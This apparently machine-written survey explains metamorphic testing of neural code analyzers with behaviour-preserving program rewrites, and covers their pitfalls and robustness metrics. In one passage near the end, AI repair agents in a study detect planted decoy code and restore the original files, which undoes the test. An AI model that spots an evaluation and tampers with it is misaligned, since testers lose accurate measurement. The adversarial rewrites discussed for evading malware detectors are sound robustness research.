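# Testing neural program analyzers with equivalent and slightly changed programs

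## Learned program analyzers and the problem of testing them

A neural program analyzer is a neural network that takes source code as input and predicts something about it, such as whether a function contains a bug, what type a variable has, or what name would suit a method. Conventional analysis tools apply rules written by their developers, whereas a neural analyzer learns from large collections of existing code. Its developers cannot tell from its weights which features of a program a prediction depends on, but they can test it. A common test changes a program so that the correct answer should either stay the same or reverse, then checks whether the prediction does the same.

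### What goes in and what comes out

In method naming, the model receives the body of a method without its name and returns candidate names, each with a probability. In *code2vec*, Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018) trained a network for this task on 14 million Java methods. Given a method that copies an array back to front, its top candidate was `reverseArray`, with a probability of 77.34%. Alon and colleagues chose method naming because it is hard to reduce a method body, which may contain hundreds of expressions and statements, to one label. They expected a network that can do this to do well at other tasks, such as flagging suspected malware.

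Many bug and vulnerability detectors take a function and return yes or no. *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs* (Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi, 2017) introduced a more specific task called variable misuse. The model gets a source file with one occurrence of a variable blanked out, and has to pick the variable that belongs there from those the compiler would accept. If it confidently picks a different variable from the programmer's, there may be a bug. The paper's best model picked the original variable 85.5% of the time in projects that had contributed files to its training, and 78.2% in projects that had not. Allamanis and his colleagues then manually reviewed a sample of the most confident predictions that differed from the code in RavenDB, a database, and Roslyn, Microsoft's C# compiler, and found three real bugs in each.

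Type prediction is useful in languages such as Python and TypeScript, where programmers may leave types out. DeepTyper, an early system, turns a sequence of tokens into a sequence of types, with a probability distribution for every identifier. It has a fixed list of 11,830 types, so it cannot predict a type that the program declares unless that type also occurred in training. It can also give two occurrences of the same variable different types. *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check?* (2023) explains that one layer of the network encourages agreement but cannot enforce it. Rule-based tools remain competitive. In the comparison in *Typify* (2026), HiTyper, which combines a network with static analysis, got a Python function's return type exactly right on its first guess 46.8% of the time, against 38.4% for a tool with no learned component.

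### One function in three forms

A neural network computes with vectors of numbers, so someone has to choose how to convert a program into vectors. That choice determines how a given edit can change the network's input. The function below comes from *Towards Demystifying Dimensions of Source Code Embeddings* (2020). code2vec predicted the name `swap` for it, with a score of 95.47%.

```
void f(int a, int b) {
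    int temp = a;
    a = b;
    b = temp;
}
```

The simplest form is a sequence of tokens. The three lines of the body make thirteen tokens, beginning with `int`, `temp`, `=`, `a`, `;`. The sequence doesn't mark the two occurrences of `temp` as the same variable or the second line as an assignment, so a network that takes tokens has to learn such things from data.

code2vec starts instead from the abstract syntax tree (AST), the tree of statements and expressions that a parser builds. It takes pairs of leaves and records the route through the tree from one to the other. Alon and colleagues call the result a path-context: the text of the first leaf, the path, and the text of the last leaf. In their notation the second line of the function gives

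⟨a, (NameExpr ↑ AssignExpr ↓ NameExpr), b⟩

and the third line gives the same path with `b` and `temp` at its ends. The seven leaves of the body form 21 pairs, before limits on the length and width of paths remove any.

The network looks up a learned vector for each part of a path-context, joins the three into one vector cᵢ, and compresses that to c̃ᵢ = tanh(W·cᵢ), where W is a learned matrix. It then weighs the path-contexts against each other by means of one more learned vector, u:

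αᵢ = exp(c̃ᵢ·u) / Σⱼ exp(c̃ⱼ·u)

The weighted sum v = Σᵢ αᵢc̃ᵢ represents the whole function. The probability of each name in the vocabulary is proportional to exp(v·y), where y is the learned vector for that name. For testing, it matters that the network can only output names from its training data and that each whole path has its own entry in the lookup table. If an edit changes one node on a path, the lookup returns an entry with entirely different numbers, or finds none.

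Allamanis and colleagues build a graph on top of the tree. Child edges represent the tree's structure, and NextToken edges link each token to its successor. Other edges track how data moves through the program. LastWrite links a variable to the places where the program may last have written to it, LastRead does the same for reads, and ComputedFrom links the left side of an assignment to the variables on the right. In the example, `b` in the third line has a ComputedFrom edge to `temp`, which has a LastWrite edge to the `temp` in the first line. That `temp` has a ComputedFrom edge to `a`. These three edges are enough to establish that `b` ends up with the old value of `a`.

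Other edges represent control. *Learning Semantic Program Embeddings with Graph Interval Neural Network* (2020) lists GuardedBy, which joins a variable in the true branch of an `if` statement to the condition that uses it, and GuardedByNegation, which does the same for the false branch. The swap function has no branches, so it has neither edge. A gated graph neural network (GGNN) gives every node a vector and updates it from its neighbours' vectors, here for eight rounds.

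The extra edges improve accuracy at variable misuse. With only Child and NextToken edges, accuracy fell from 85.5% to 55.3%, while with every edge type except those two it fell only to 78.4%. Removing the text labels from the nodes barely changed accuracy on this task (84.3%), but it reduced accuracy at naming variables from 53.6% to 31.8%. A network can therefore solve variable misuse nearly as well without names, though one trained with names may still rely on them.

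### Three generations of models

In *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, a review of 45 papers, Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025) sort the models into three groups, from oldest to newest. The oldest group, which includes code2vec and GGNN, consists of networks that researchers train from scratch for a single task. Models in the second group first learn from a large body of code, before they are trained for a specific task. *CodeBERT* (2020) presents one of these, a Transformer trained on code in six programming languages and the documentation of its functions. A developer then fine-tunes the model by training it a little further on labelled examples of the task. The newest group consists of general language models such as GPT-4, which take the code and a question about it in a prompt and need no further training.

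Type prediction has developed in much the same way. According to the survey *Deep Learning for Code Intelligence* (2024), researchers first used a recurrent network (DeepTyper), then graph-based models (LambdaNet and Typilus), and later framed the problem as a fill-in-the-blank task for CodeBERT.

The last change affects testers the most. code2vec picks from a fixed list of names, so two outputs either match or don't. A general language model answers in free text, and Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that its answer to an unchanged prompt can vary between runs, sometimes even with settings meant to prevent this. If the answer changes after an edit, the edit may therefore not be the cause.

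### Testing without knowing the right answer

Software testers call whatever tells them if an output is correct a test oracle. For a sorting program an oracle is easy to write: check that the output holds the same items as the input, in order. For a neural program analyzer there is usually none once the code is new. Researchers who measure accuracy take their labels from code that already exists: the name the programmer chose, the type she wrote down, the variable that stood in the slot. New code that still lacks a name or a type offers nothing to compare with, which is why anyone would run the analyzer on it in the first place. For a vulnerability, somebody would have to audit the function. (Even the existing labels can mislead, since a piece of code may have several right answers or none that the code alone can settle, a problem that gets its own section below.)

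The way around this problem predates neural program analyzers. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) observed that testers normally discard tests that have passed, and proposed using them to build new ones. The textbook example is a program that computes sines. The tester may not know the hundredth digit of sin 1.234, but sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, so the program must return the same digits for 1.234 and π − 1.234, apart from rounding. If it doesn't, the tester knows that at least one of the outputs is wrong, without knowing either correct value.

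One example from Chen and colleagues is closer to source code. A program solves three linear equations and correctly returns (0, 0, ⅓). When the second and third equations are swapped, the solution should stay the same, but the program reports that there is none, because of a fault in how it picks the row to work with. Substituting the first answer back into the equations would not have exposed this fault, since that answer was correct.

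The rule that links the inputs and the outputs is a metamorphic relation. Zheng and colleagues define it, for a system that computes a function f, as a relation over two or more inputs and their outputs that must hold if the system is correct. A tester chooses a source input, transforms it into a follow-up input, runs the system on both and checks the relation. To carry this over to analyzers, let the source input be a program p and let T be a semantics-preserving rewrite, a change to the text of the program that leaves its behaviour the same for every input. The relation is then

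f(T(p)) = f(p)

Passing such a test is weak evidence that a program is correct, so consistency is worth measuring only alongside accuracy. A program that returned zero for every angle would satisfy the sine relation, and a model that named every method `get` would always be consistent.

A failed test is also harder to interpret than it is for sines. It shows that a prediction is wrong only if both programs have the same correct label, and equal behaviour does not quite guarantee that. For example, Java passes integers by value, so the swap function `f` exchanges its own two copies and changes nothing for its caller. Deleting all three lines would preserve its behaviour for every input, but `swap` would no longer be a sensible name for what is left. An edit can also change a program's behaviour without changing its label. Asgari and colleagues cite work on type prediction in which the testers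 changed integer literals. Writing 8 for 7 alters what a program computes, but the type is still an integer. The relation therefore needs a label-preserving edit, one that leaves the correct answer for the task unchanged. Rewrites that keep the behaviour are popular because they come close to this for most tasks and because a tool can produce thousands of them.

### The isPrime example

Rabin, Wang and Alipour (2019), in *Testing Neural Program Analyzers*, applied the idea to code2vec. They gave its online demonstration a Java method that uses a `for` loop to check whether a number is prime, and the top prediction was `isPrime`. When they replaced the `for` loop with a `while` loop, the top prediction was `skip`, and `isPrime` was not among the first five. They did not test for a cause, but the construction of code2vec suggests a likely one. Exchanging the loop changes the nodes on every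 path that runs through it, so the network looks up different vectors for much of the method.

They implemented five transformations:

- renaming a variable throughout the method
- exchanging `for` and `while` loops
- swapping `true` and `false`, and negating the conditions to match
- turning a `switch` statement into `if` and `else`
- reordering statements where the order makes no difference

None of the five worked substantially better than the others. The paper also lists five open challenges: which types of transformation to use, how to make sure they preserve equivalence, where in a program to apply them, how to control the strategy for applying them, and how to evaluate the transformed programs.

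That last item involves what Rabin and colleagues called the main difficulty of the oracle. Their relation required only that the model behave *similarly* on both programs, so they needed a way to measure similarity between predictions, and they were trying out a threshold. A threshold can allow for minor changes, such as a switch from `size` to `getSize`, which is hardly a failure. However, among the names whose learned vectors lie closest to each other in code2vec, Alon and colleagues list not only `size` with `getSize` and `length`, which seems fair, but also `equal` with `notEqual`. A threshold on the distance between vectors could therefore let a complete reversal of meaning pass as a near match.

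The paper's evidence is thin, and it was presented as work in progress. It rests on a small set of examples and a single model. The isPrime pair shows that code2vec can fail in this way on a program familiar to students, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

### Three different aims

Asgari and colleagues found the same basic procedure in the literature under several names, including adversarial attacks, counterfactual examples and obfuscation. Some of the variation is only in vocabulary, but some reflects differences in what the testers wanted to know.

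One aim of testing is to estimate how often a model fails. Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) did this in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, a larger study that followed the 2019 paper. They now required changed programs to produce the same outputs as the originals, not merely be similar to them. They applied six kinds of rewrite wherever each would fit, which produced 2,822,810 changed methods. Renaming one variable changed code2vec's prediction in 42% to 55% of cases, depending on the dataset. Such figures depend on the mix of rewrites and programs tested.

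The second aim is to find the worst case by searching for it. Someone trying to slip malware past a detector needs only one rewrite that works and can try many, so a low average failure rate offers little protection. If each rewrite of a program had an independent 1% chance of changing the prediction, a search through a hundred of them would succeed on about 63% of programs. Attacks on code are usually required to leave the program's behaviour unchanged. Research on images usually limits attacks to changes too small to notice, but that limit does not transfer well to code, because, as *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2020) notes, a minor edit can drastically alter what a program does.

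The remaining aim is to find out what a prediction depends on. In an example from the 2020 study, code2vec correctly named a method `compareTo`. When the method's parameter was renamed from `other` to `var0`, a common name that occurs in more than 75,000 Java classes on GitHub, the prediction became `getCount`. Nothing else had changed, so the correct prediction had depended on the word `other`. Edits made for this purpose need not preserve behaviour. Rabin and colleagues mention earlier work that deleted a fragment of a program to measure its effect on the output. code2vec's attention weights αᵢ take less work to check, and they show how much each path contributed to the vector for the whole method. But they don't show whether the prediction would have stayed the same without that path. To find that out, the tester has to change the program and run the model again.

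## Rewriting a program without changing what it does

### What counts as the same behaviour

A rewrite is useful for testing only if the new program does what the old one did. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that repair software, requires both programs to return the same value or raise the same exception on every input, and to have the same visible effects, such as the text they print or the files they write. If one program halts, the other must too. Equivalent programs can still differ in running time and memory use.

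The rules of the language determine what a program can observe. A Python function can list its own local variables by calling `locals()`, so adding an unused variable may still change its output. The C standard sets no requirements for a program that reads past the end of an array, so a rewrite could remove the faulty read and still count as equivalent under the standard. That definition is too loose for testing a vulnerability detector, so testers have to treat such faults as part of the program's behaviour.

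No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. For any program Q that prints nothing, a function that runs Q and then returns 0 is equivalent to a function that returns 0 at once exactly when Q halts. A general equivalence checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auto-SPT* that this also rules out a perfect detector of duplicated code, since such a detector would have to be an equivalence checker.

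Testers get around this by building the second program from the first. A rewrite rule has a pattern to look for, a replacement, and a side condition that a tool can check in the code. The condition must be sufficient for the rewrite to be safe, but it need not be necessary. When Mahmud and colleagues' tool cannot establish the condition, it leaves the code unchanged, so it misses some places where the rewrite would have been safe.

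### The main kinds of rewrite

Asgari and colleagues found 121 different rewrites in the 45 papers they reviewed. Some form of renaming occurs in 86.5% of the papers, dead code in 64.5% and changes to control flow in 58%. The review gives two figures each for changes to data (50% and 45.5%) and changes to comments (6% and 9%). It lists 20 papers for data and 4 for comments, which is closer to 45.5% and 9%. Asgari and colleagues suggest that renaming and dead code are popular because these rewrites leave the tester the most freedom and can carry over features from code with a different label. For instance, a tester could give a safe function a variable name that is typical of vulnerable ones.

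The following C function counts the elements of an array that are greater than `k`.

```
int count_above(const int *a, int len, int k) {
    int n = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < len; i++)
        if (a[i] > k)
            n++;
    return n;
}
```

The table shows the main kinds of rewrite, on lines from this function where possible.

| Rewrite | Before | After | Tokens | AST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
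| Renaming | `int n = 0;` | `int total = 0;` | every occurrence of the name changes | same shape, different text in the leaves |
| Dead code | `return n;` | `if (0) n = 7; return n;` | new tokens, old ones unchanged | an extra subtree |
| Loop exchange | `for (int i = 0; i < len; i++) {…}` | `int i = 0; while (i < len) {… i++;}` | keyword changes, `i++` moves | many nodes removed and inserted |
| Branch exchange | `if (c) f(); else g();` | `if (!(c)) g(); else f();` | negation added, branches trade places | a new "not" node, two subtrees swapped |
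| Data re-encoding | `n = 8;` | `n = 2 * 4;` | one token becomes three | a leaf becomes a small subtree |
| Reordering | `lo = 0; hi = len;` | `hi = len; lo = 0;` | same tokens in another order | two subtrees swapped |
| Moving code into a function | `c = a + b;` | `c = add(a, b);` | operator gives way to a call | a call node replaces the old expression |
| Comments | `n++;` | `n++; /* found one */` | new text, if the tokenizer keeps comments | none |

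Each rewrite has its own side condition. For renaming, the new name must not already be in use anywhere in the variable's scope. If a tool renames `n` to `i` in this C program, the program still compiles, because C lets a loop declare its own `i` that hides an outer one. The `i++` under the `if` then advances the loop counter, and the function returns the outer `i`, which is always 0. Java's compiler would reject the equivalent Java program.

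Code elsewhere must not rely on the old name either. A Python caller can pass an argument by name, so renaming a parameter may break code in another file. Mahmud and colleagues did not rename parameters, imported names, loop variables or any variable that a function assigns more than once. The choice of new name also matters. Rabin and colleagues used `var` and a number, while Mahmud and colleagues looked for a synonym in a dictionary and used five random letters if they found none. In their review, Asgari and colleagues count 15 kinds of renaming.

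Dead code sounds harmless, since it never runs. But Python decides which variables are local by looking for assignments anywhere in the function, including in branches that can never execute:

```
total = 10

def show():
    if False:
        total = 0
    print(total)
```

Without the `if`, this function prints 10. With it, `total` becomes a local variable without a value, and the last line raises an error. An inserted variable therefore needs a name that the function doesn't use. Adding an unused method can also change what a program does, because some Python classes, such as enumerations, inspect their own contents, so Mahmud and colleagues skip those classes.

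Rewriting control flow can also change what a program does. Branch exchange has to put the condition in brackets before negating it, because C parses `!a > b` as `(!a) > b`. A tool can split `if (a && b)` into two nested `if` statements, but it has to copy any `else` to both levels, or nothing will run when `a` is false. A tool that turns a `switch` into `if` statements has to check that every case ends in `break`, since otherwise execution continues into the next case.

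Data re-encoding can preserve a value but change its type. The character code of `A` is 65, but in C++ `cout << 'A'` prints `A` and `cout << 65` prints `65`. Swapping the operands of `+` is safe for numbers, but not for strings or lists. Python code usually doesn't declare types, so Mahmud and colleagues first ran a type-inference tool and swapped only operands whose types the tool could establish.

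Swapping two statements preserves a program's behavior if neither depends on the other through data or control. The statements in `lo = 0; hi = len;` are clearly independent. For `*p = 0; x = *q;`, independence depends on whether `p` and `q` point to the same memory location, which a tool often cannot determine.

When a tool moves code into a new function, it has to pass back any local variables that the code changes, and the code must not contain a `return` meant for the old function. If a model takes one function at a time, the moved code also disappears from its input, and what remains may not be enough to determine the answer. A later section discusses this problem.

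Comments and whitespace are not part of the syntax tree, so code2vec cannot respond to them, whereas a general language model receives them like any other text. Editing them can still change what a program does, because indentation has meaning in Python and removing a line break in C can pull the next statement into a `//` comment.

### A loop that never ends

The usual recipe for loop exchange, which Asgari and colleagues repeat, turns `for (init; condition; update) { body }` into `init; while (condition) { body; update; }`. It fails if the body contains `continue`. Here is the counting loop again, written so that it skips small elements:

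```
for (int i = 0; i < len; i++) {
    if (a[i] <= k)
        continue;
    n++;
}
```

The recipe produces this:

```
int i = 0;
while (i < len) {
    if (a[i] <= k)
        continue;
    n++;
    i++;
}
```

`continue` jumps to the update in a `for` loop but to the condition in a `while` loop. On the array {5, 2, 9} with `k` = 3, the original loop counts the 5, skips the 2, counts the 9 and ends with `n` = 2. The new loop counts the 5 and moves on to index 1, where `continue` jumps back to the condition without running `i++`. The index stays at 1, so the loop never ends. On the array {5, 9}, which has nothing to skip, both versions give 2.

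A correct tool either leaves loops that contain `continue` unchanged or copies the update in front of each `continue`, except those that belong to a nested loop. The Python version by Mahmud and colleagues avoids this problem by fetching the next item at the start of each iteration. But Python allows an `else` after a loop, which runs only if no `break` ended the loop, so the tool adds a flag and sets it before every `break`.

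A fault like this can corrupt a test without anyone noticing. An endless loop is a bug, and it can be a vulnerability if an attacker can trigger it to hang a server. A detector might correctly call the original program safe and the rewritten version vulnerable, and the tester would wrongly record a failure.

### How well published rewrites hold up

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, tried to reuse other people's rewrites on Devign, a dataset of 27,318 C and C++ functions labeled vulnerable or non-vulnerable. They found 94 rewrites across 28 papers. Nineteen of the papers shared their code, and the code from seven of those could handle C or C++. Four of the seven offered more than one rewrite, and together those four supplied 39.

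For each of the 39, Hort and colleagues read up to 20 rewritten functions and dropped the rewrite if any of them had changed meaning. They dropped 23 and kept 16. One of the faulty rewrites moved the declaration of a variable into the loop that used it:

```
unsigned i;                          for (unsigned i = 0; i < 10; i++)
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++)                 foo();
    foo();                           for (i = 0; i < 10; i++)
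for (i = 0; i < 10; i++)                 bar();
    bar();
```

In the version on the right, the second loop uses a variable that no longer exists there. Another tool renamed variables without accounting for the assembly code that some C functions in Devign contain.

A single bad result was enough to exclude a rewrite, and its developers had often built it for a different task and different data, so the 59% exclusion rate does not mean that 59% of the programs in earlier studies were faulty. The 16 rewrites that passed may still be incorrect, because a rewrite that breaks one function in fifty would pass a sample of 20 about two times in three.

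Because a detector may give different answers for equivalent functions, Hort and colleagues tested whether a vote over those answers would be more accurate than the answer for the original function alone. They used two fine-tuned models, VulBERTa and PLBART. Each function in the test set had 6.3 rewritten versions on average, and the prediction for a rewritten version differed from the prediction for the original in 49% of cases, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

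Voting lowered the accuracy of both models. VulBERTa's fell from 64.71% to 51.43% with a majority vote, and to 52.49% when Hort and colleagues averaged the probabilities. PLBART's fell from 61.79% to 48.13% with a majority vote, and reached only 59.19% even with weights tuned on separate data. Since 54% of the functions in Devign are non-vulnerable, a detector that labeled every function non-vulnerable would have beaten both majority votes. Voting helps when the individual predictions are better than guesses, and on the rewritten functions they seem to have been barely better.

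### Checking a rewrite

Compiling the result is the easiest check. It would have caught the missing variable in the example from Hort and colleagues, but not the endless loop or the renamed C function that always returns 0. It also works only if the original code compiles, and a function cut out of its project often doesn't, because the types and functions it refers to are missing.

Running tests catches more. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 Python rewrites at every possible place in three projects and ran the projects' test suites, which have between 10,060 and 19,917 tests. Every test gave the same outcome as before. They call this "not a proof of equivalence", since a test suite covers only part of what a program can do. For example, the endless loop above would pass any test in which all the elements are greater than `k`.

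They did not rerun the suites for every combination of rewrites, reasoning that if each step preserves behaviour, the whole series must too. This holds if every step does preserve behaviour. But a rule with a rare fault is likely to change behaviour somewhere when it is used widely, because a single rewritten repository may contain thousands of changed places.

Tests matter even more when a language model invents the rewrites. Hooda and colleagues had a model propose new rewrites and write the programs to apply them, then used unit tests to check equivalence. They tried 20 of these rewrites on 1,000 programs. The most widely applicable one changed 840 programs that still passed their tests, and the least applicable changed only 11. For each rewrite, they generated several implementations and kept the one with the best score, which combined whether the new program passed its tests with how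 different a clone detector judged it to be from the original. The weakness of this score is that an implementation that changes behaviour in a way the tests don't cover would do well, because the new program would still pass and the detector would correctly judge it to be different.

Manual inspection works on code that nobody can run, so it suited Devign. But it is slow, so reviewers check only a sample and can miss rare faults.

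Other tools try to prove equivalence. A bounded model checker translates both programs into a logical formula and has a solver look for an input on which they differ. It considers all inputs at once, but it follows loops only for a fixed number of iterations and needs a definition or model of every function the code calls. Hort and colleagues would prefer a shared library of rewrite rules, each proved correct. Such a proof would cover every program that meets the rule's side condition, although a programmer could still implement the rule incorrectly.

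### Code that nobody would write

A rewrite can pass all these checks and still produce code that no programmer would write. Researchers call the resemblance to ordinary code naturalness, and they often measure it with a language model. For a piece of code c with tokens t₁ to tₙ, the cross-entropy is

H(c) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. With logarithms to base 2, H is 1 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 3 if it gives every token one eighth. Lower values mean more natural code.

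Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, asked developers which rewrites seem natural. They first interviewed four senior developers, three of whom were unsure what "natural" meant for a change to code. Based on the interviews, they defined a rewrite as unnatural if it makes the code harder to read or breaks the code's conventions. Ten developers then judged 1,098 rewrites of real Java bugs, with five developers judging each rewrite. At least four of the five found 641 of the rewrites natural (58%) and 214 unnatural (19%). There was no clear majority on the other 243, and overall agreement between the developers was only fair. The judging took about 60 hours and cost around $800.

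Changes to whole statements were unnatural most often, in more than 60% of cases. In one case, a tool swapped the branches of an `if` that began an `else if` chain. This nested the rest of the chain inside the first branch, and four of the five judges thought the code had become harder to read.

To automate the judgement, Le-Cong and colleagues used the relative change in cross-entropy from the original to the rewritten program, since the original may already be odd. Given one natural and one unnatural rewrite, this measure ranks them correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That may be enough to filter a large set of rewrites, but it is not enough to judge individual ones.

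Researchers disagree about whether a failure on unnatural code should count. Le-Cong and colleagues call such failures false alarms, because the code rarely occurs and fixing them would waste effort. In their tests of seven systems that write patches for bugs, unnatural rewrites accounted for 24.6% of the cases in which patch quality changed, and clearly natural ones for 52.4%. Leaving out unnatural rewrites can also change how systems compare. With all rewrites, the share of bugs for which SelfAPR found a patch that passed the tests fell by 24.3%, compared with 15.8% for RewardRepair. With natural rewrites alone, it fell by 14.6% for SelfAPR and 12.4% for RewardRepair.

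"False alarm" is too strong a term for these results. Unnatural rewrites made up 19% of the total and caused about 25% of the changes, so they were roughly 1.4 times as likely as natural ones to change the result. With natural rewrites alone, the result still changed for 8.8% to 29.4% of the bugs, depending on the system.

There are also good reasons to test on strange code. Someone hiding malware doesn't care whether a reviewer finds the code readable. Hooda and colleagues add that minifiers, formatters and optimising compilers often turn real code into text that nobody would type. Naturalness also doesn't matter much when the aim is to find out what a prediction depends on.

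AI agents can also notice an unnatural rewrite and undo it, so that the test no longer measures its effect. Mahmud and colleagues planted unused methods and strings as decoys, with names taken from the bug report the agent was given. When there were too many decoys, agents often detected the tampering and restored the original files, so the researchers limited the number. Le-Cong and colleagues are right to give natural rewrites priority when the goal is to estimate how often a tool will fail in everyday use. But leaving unnatural rewrites out of tests of a malware detector would hide the failures that an attacker is most likely to exploit.

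### Edits that keep only the label

If the correct answer to a task depends only on what a program does, every semantics-preserving rewrite is also label-preserving. But some label-preserving edits change what the program does, as in the earlier example of replacing 7 with 8.

Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, used such edits to test type prediction. One of their examples is a JavaScript function that reads a colour code:

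```
(hex, radix) => {
    v = parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix);
    red = v >> 16;
}
```

In one illustration, renaming the parameter `hex` to `color`, an ordinary rewrite, alone made the model predict that it was a number instead of a string. The model still predicted the right type for the result of `parseInt`, but its confidence in that prediction dropped from 1.0 to 0.6.

Changing the 16 to an 8 would alter the result but none of the types. Replacing one string with another of the same kind would also leave the types unchanged. Bielik and Vechev write Δ(x) for the set of all valid modifications of a sample x. They require a robust model to predict correctly or abstain for every modification in the set. (The section on repairs covers how they trained a model to do this.) For type prediction, Δ(x) can include changes to integer literals as well as renamings, so a tester can check whether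 a model associates a type with particular values.

The task determines which of these edits preserve the correct answer. For type prediction, exchanging 16 and 1.5 is harmless in JavaScript, where both are numbers, but it would change the correct answer in a language with separate types for integers and fractions. For a vulnerability detector, even exchanging 16 and 8 may change the answer, because the number could be the size of a buffer.

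## Comparing the predictions before and after

Under the strictest rule, a model passes a test if its prediction for the rewritten method m′ is identical to its prediction for the original method m:

f(m′) = f(m)

A single pair is weak evidence, so researchers summarize thousands of pairs as a rate, but they have not agreed on which rate to use. Asgari and colleagues found more than 60 names for metrics in the 45 papers they reviewed. By their count, 16 papers report an F1 score (defined below), 13 report accuracy, 12 report some form of attack success rate, and only three report the prediction change rate. The same predictions can look stable by one of these measures and unstable by another.

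### The rates and their formulas

The prediction change rate is the share of rewritten programs on which the prediction differs from the one for the original. If M′ is the set of all rewritten programs, then

prediction change rate = |{m′ ∈ M′ : f(m′) ≠ f(m)}| / |M′|

A tester can compute this rate without knowing any correct answers, so it also works on new code. The tester needs to state what M′ includes, because some changes only fit some functions. Loop exchange, for example, only fits functions that have a loop. If 200 of 1,000 functions have one and 40 predictions change, the rate is 20% among the rewritten functions and 4% among all 1,000. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026), a study of tools that judge whether two pieces of code do the same job, gives its results both ways.

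The accuracy drop needs labels. For N programs, it is

accuracy drop = (number correct before − number correct after) / N

Some researchers divide the drop in accuracy by the original accuracy. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) calculates this relative drop as 100 × (1 − s/s₀), where s₀ and s are the success rates before and after the change. Dividing by a low original score makes a change look larger. With one of the paper's transformations, the success rate of an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 16.7% to 26.7%, while that of an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 63.3% to 30.0%. The fall is more than three times as large as the rise in percentage points, but the rise is larger in relative terms, at 60% against 53%.

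The attack success rate leaves out every program that the model got wrong to begin with:

attack success rate = (correct programs for which a search finds a rewrite that makes the prediction wrong) / (correct programs)

One successful rewrite is enough for a program to count, so the rate cannot fall as the search tries more rewrites. If the tester makes one rewrite per program and doesn't search, the formula gives the share of correct predictions lost.

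### Five outcomes

When the correct answers are known, each pair of predictions has one of five outcomes, which Rabin and colleagues counted separately:

- a correct prediction stays correct
- a correct prediction becomes wrong
- a wrong prediction stays the same
- a wrong prediction becomes correct
- a wrong prediction becomes a different wrong prediction

A yes/no detector cannot produce the last of these, because it has only one wrong answer to give for each function.

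L is the number of correct predictions lost, G is the number gained, and D is the number of predictions that change from one wrong answer to another. For N programs with one rewrite each, the accuracy drop is (L − G)/N and the prediction change rate is (L + G + D)/N. Gains offset losses in the accuracy drop but add to them in the change rate.

Suppose a yes/no detector classifies 700 of 1,000 functions correctly. After the functions are rewritten, it gets 100 of those 700 wrong and 60 of the other 300 right.

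| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Wrong before | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

Accuracy fell only from 70% to 66%, although 160 of the 1,000 predictions (16%) changed and 100 of the 700 correct predictions (14.3%) became wrong. Accuracy would have stayed at 70% if 300 correct predictions had become wrong and all 300 wrong ones had become correct, even though 60% of the predictions would have changed.

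Gains and losses also cancel in real models. In *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, Aditi (2026) had two language models read hardware designs and write assertions, which are formal statements of the conditions under which the design assigns a value to a signal. When neutral names such as `id_000` replaced the original ones, the number of assertions DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite got right rose from 159 of 295 (53.9%) to 188 (63.7%). Accuracy alone would have shown an improvement, but the model gained 60 correct assertions and lost 31, or 19.5% of the original 159. Across both models and three kinds of rewrite, the share lost ranged from 9.7% to 27.0%. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) describes the same masking in language models that answer general questions with irrelevant text added.

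Stability alone is no better as a guide. Like the model that names every method `get`, a detector that labels every function "clean" passes every stability test but misses every vulnerability.

Accurate models tend to be stable in some settings but not in others. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that when multiple-choice options were reordered, language models changed their answers far less often where accuracy was higher (a rank correlation of −0.95). For vulnerability detectors, *SoK* (2025) found little correlation between accuracy on the original code and robustness to changes. The two papers define stability differently, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither result justifies inferring stability from accuracy or accuracy from stability.

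A single figure can cover both properties. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) proposes a strict measure that counts a program only if the model answers correctly on all n of its variants. There the variants are different inputs to the same program, but the idea carries over to rewrites:

strict robustness = (1/|P|) Σₚ Πᵢ 1[f(pᵢ) = yᵢ]

Here pᵢ is the i-th variant of program p, yᵢ is its correct answer, and the bracket is 1 if the model's answer for pᵢ matches yᵢ and 0 otherwise. The detector that always answers "clean" would score 54% on Devign, the share of its functions that are non-vulnerable. The score depends heavily on the number of variants, n. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each variant right would score 90% with one variant and 35% with ten.

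*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a version for code generation that counts changes in both directions. A correct answer counts as lost if any of the variants makes it wrong, and a wrong answer counts as gained if any of them makes it right. Both counts grow with the number of variants, so they mean little unless the researcher also reports that number.

### Softer rules

Requiring identical outputs can be a mistake. Suppose a detector answers "vulnerable" when its probability is at least 0.5. It fails the test if a rewrite moves the probability from 0.51 to 0.49, which is a tiny change, but passes if a rewrite moves it from 0.99 to 0.51, even though it has lost nearly all its confidence.

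A tester can instead set a threshold t and record a failure whenever |p − p′| > t, where p and p′ are the two probabilities. With t = 0.2, both verdicts reverse. Another option is to average the size of the change over all rewrites, which avoids a cut-off. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) does this for image classifiers, adding up the absolute differences across all classes:

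S(x) = E[ ‖p(x) − p(x′)‖₁ ]

For a yes/no detector, this is twice the change in p, so the two cases above score 0.04 and 0.96. Neither rule fits every purpose. A developer who sees only the detector's answer cares whether the probability crossed 0.5, even if it changed very little.

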